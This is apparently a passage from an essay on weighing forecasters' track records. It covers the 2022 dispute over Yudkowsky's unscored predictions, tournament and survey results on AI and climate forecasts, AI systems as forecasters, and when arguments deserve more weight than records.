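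Forecasters can also be assessed before any question resolves, by comparing their first forecasts with the crowd's combined forecast. People whose first forecasts were close to the crowd's tended to be more accurate on other questions, with a correlation of 0.52. This helps identify sensible forecasters quickly, but it would also mark down someone who disagrees with the crowd and is right, who might be the person a client most wants to find.

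### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

In 2022, people disagreed about how to judge Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI researcher and writer who has very few scored forecasts. He has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. In April and May, after companies released new systems, forecasters on Metaculus twice moved their expected date for a weak form of general AI several years closer. Yudkowsky mocked people on Twitter for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions".

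The jibe rested on a sound principle. A forecaster who expects to say 2036 next year should say 2036 now, so a good forecaster's future changes should be as likely to be later as earlier. But a large change isn't always a mistake. One Metaculus forecaster said they had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in a single system. After DeepMind released Gato, which combined them, the forecaster moved their prediction from 2034 to 2026.

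Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky was criticising people who published scored forecasts when he had published none himself. According to the post, to have a track record, a forecaster must register predictions in advance, express them as probabilities, word them clearly enough for people to agree on the outcome, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may come at some unknowable time, then takes credit whenever the market falls.

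Yudkowsky replied that his first tweet had implicitly predicted another shift by Metaculus within three years, and that the shift came within a month. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if it hadn't come, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. The prediction was also easy to get right. The expected date on Metaculus's question about general AI was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 by September and later 2038. When a date moves this much, it is likely to move five years closer at some point in three years, whatever happens in AI.

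Yudkowsky also claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about how AI would develop. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky was closer to the truth overall, particularly about how soon AI would matter. But the debate was mainly about whether a small group could use AI to take over the world quickly, and Christiano thought this looked even less likely by 2022, when leading projects were spending billions. Yudkowsky and Hanson had not given probabilities for specific events, so readers had to decide how much weight each point deserved.

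Christiano and Yudkowsky had one scored comparison, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The squared errors were 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky did better, although both had thought success unlikely. With a k of 20, a single question gets less than 5% of the weight. Christiano had said in advance that the result would be "mostly noise".

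Yudkowsky said he didn't give dates because his explicit probabilities might be worse than his intuitions, and because such dates could harm people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who is very unsure can give a wide range of dates. Other commenters suggested that forecasting on Metaculus takes a lot of time for little reward, and that a prominent person's wrong date would be easy for opponents to attack. These are plausible reasons for having no record, so the lack of one is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's accuracy, but he still shouldn't get the credit he would have earned with a good record.

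Kokotajlo, who wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", took a more moderate position in the same discussion. He believed his forecasts about general AI were better than Metaculus's, but he didn't claim a better record. He also thought it reasonable for outsiders who didn't know the subject well to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. After Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great forecasting record, Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".

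### Was the demand selective?

Critics of the post complained that Jotto999 had demanded more of Yudkowsky than of others. David Manheim, who agreed with the main argument, wrote in a later review that the post focused too much on Yudkowsky, since very few people in the same community had substantial forecasting records. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that Yudkowsky had said one Metaculus estimate was wrong, which doesn't require being a better forecaster in general. A physicist, for example, could reasonably think Metaculus was wrong about a single physics question.

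In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which used past statements to argue that Yudkowsky's record was "at best fairly mixed". Jotto999 promoted the essay, although most of these statements were not scored forecasts either. Bensinger's strongest complaint was that Jotto999 had earlier refused to count informal successes as a track record but was willing to count informal failures.

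Jotto999 replied that when someone without a scored record suggests they have predicted events well, it is fair to point to statements that look wrong. That is reasonable, because a few bad predictions can rebut a claim to an excellent record. But they can't show that the record is poor unless someone collects the good predictions in the same way, and Garfinkel had deliberately chosen negative examples. Bensinger was right about the standard, but Yudkowsky's successes did not meet it, as Jotto999 pointed out.

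Garfinkel concluded only that people should be wary of giving Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time. Applying shrinkage to a mixed and mostly unscored record leads to a similar approach, which is to stay near the average of a well-chosen group.

One critic called the conclusion wild, because Yudkowsky had recognised the importance of AI risk long before most people, and pioneers in a new field can be expected to make mistakes. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. Someone who often notices important problems early is still worth reading even if their probabilities are too extreme, and readers can take a problem seriously without adopting that person's estimate.

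### How far accuracy carries over

A record is most informative about questions like those it contains. In Tetlock's study of experts, calibration within a person's speciality had a correlation of 0.39 with calibration outside it, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.31. If an expert's calibration was one standard deviation above average on familiar subjects, we would therefore expect it to be about 0.4 standard deviations above average on others. Luck in both scores accounts for some of this drop, so the underlying skill probably carries over better than the correlations suggest.

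The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested people on less familiar subjects, and superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than both superforecasters and specialists, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

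Despite the overall tie, results differed greatly between subjects. The table compares forecasts with outcomes on AI and climate technology. For the AI results, it shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | Higher than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | Higher than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
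| Score on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | Higher than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Yes | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which advanced faster than either group expected, and less accurate on climate technology, which advanced more slowly. A habit of expecting little change can therefore produce a good record in one field and a poor one in another. The AI questions are also closely linked, so the specialists' lead on them is weaker evidence than four separate successes would be.

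Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

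The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. But people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so listening only to the accurate forecasters would hardly change the answer. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody yet knows which of the long-term forecasts are right.

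*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Jotto999 had anticipated this objection, replying that even if most people do no better than chance on thirty-year questions about AI, those who are well calibrated on three-year questions should be more likely to succeed than those who aren't. That is plausible and a good reason to ask for short-term forecasts, but the tournament has not yet been able to test it, and its next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

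### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

Forecasters who are accurate on one question about a technology can also be inaccurate on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results for 421 people who forecast, at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 model, which some participants had not taken into account.

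| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
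| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks and reasonable on two others, but far too low on cybersecurity. It also underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern roughly threefold. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculates that with the right figure, even forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have reached only $19.2 billion. Someone hiring a forecaster for a business question should therefore not rely on a record of forecasting only benchmark scores.

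Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. In a review of the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The organisers cancelled one of the survey's eleven questions. With a k of 20, the remaining ten would justify keeping only a third of an observed lead if they were independent, and the benchmark questions are linked, so the share to keep is smaller. For this reason, one of the organisers thought that people were reading too much into the top places.

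The survey also did not settle who is right about the longer term. Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores will soon lead to machines that can do everyone's job.

### AI forecasters on unusual questions

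AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, which makes it more urgent to know how far their accuracy extends. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how their accuracy declines as questions become less ordinary, and discusses conditional questions, causal questions and questions about AI itself.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted a year later expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

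Causal questions are harder still, because even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a bad economy before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is bad and 50% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct probability of a bad economy a year later is 46% if the opposition wins and 31% if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition harms the economy, although it has no effect in this example.

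A forecaster could get excellent scores on such conditional questions and still give bad advice about how to vote. Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because no one can rerun history with a different decision. Alexander describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to use the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This would measure causal forecasting directly, but good results in a game might not carry over to real policies.

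AI progress has been unusually hard for both human and AI forecasters to predict. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. This miss alone would prove little, but Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Repeated errors in the same direction are a reason to adjust their forecasts on this subject, even if their overall records are excellent.

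### When to give more weight to the argument

A track record matters most when the listener can't check the reasoning. Tyre distinguished claims a speaker can support with public evidence from claims that rest on private judgment. If a stranger says a candidate will lose because a court has removed the candidate from the ballot, the listener can look up the ruling, and the stranger's record hardly matters. If the stranger cites a feeling about the mood of the country, the listener has little to judge it by except whether such feelings have been right before.

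Arguments also deserve more weight when the record is short or comes from a different kind of question. Garfinkel noted that track records matter less to people who have studied a debate deeply, because they have less need to rely on anyone else's judgment. But a good story can be persuasive without being likely, as Tetlock's Quebec scenarios showed. A listener should ask which predictions follow from the argument but not from a simple baseline, and look for the best case against the argument.

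An argument can be useful even if the person making it has a poor record of dated predictions. Elizabeth van Nostrand, in a comment that Bensinger shared under Jotto999's post, gave the example of someone who correctly believes that a share is overpriced but doesn't know when the price will fall. Such a person may get every date wrong and still tell a long-term investor something useful. The argument then deserves credit for explaining the price, but not for its timing.

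Bold claims need more evidence, even from someone with an excellent record. Suppose a forecaster warns of 80% of the crises that occur, and also gives a warning on 5% of the occasions when no crisis follows. If the chance of a crisis was already 50%, a warning from this forecaster raises it to 94%. If the chance was only 1%, the same warning raises it to about 14%. The forecaster is equally skilled in both cases, but when crises are rare there are far more occasions for false alarms. This is also why one extreme call by an economist proves little.

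A forecast's boldness depends on how far it departs from the baseline, not on how dramatic it sounds. Predicting that AI benchmark scores will stay flat for two years would be bold, because they have been rising quickly. Jotto999 argued that putting the risk of human extinction from AI near 99% overstated the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Another commenter replied that good records on other subjects don't show that someone can judge this risk, and that nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction. The reply weakens the case for relying on forecasters who consider the risk tiny, but it isn't evidence for 99%. Near-certainty in either direction needs a strong argument, because no existing track record can justify it.

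High stakes are another reason to check a forecast, though they don't make it less likely to be true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood that would cost a company $1 million. If protection costs $20,000, it is worth buying when the true chance is above 2%, so the forecaster could be wrong by several percentage points without changing the decision. If protection costs $90,000, the true chance has to be above 9%, and checking is much more valuable because a small error could make the purchase a mistake.

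If the sums at stake in that example were a thousand times larger, the same error would cost a thousand times more, and a second opinion that was too expensive for the original company would be cheap by comparison. It would then be worth checking even the forecaster with 150 questions, and checking a reassuring forecast as carefully as an alarming one.
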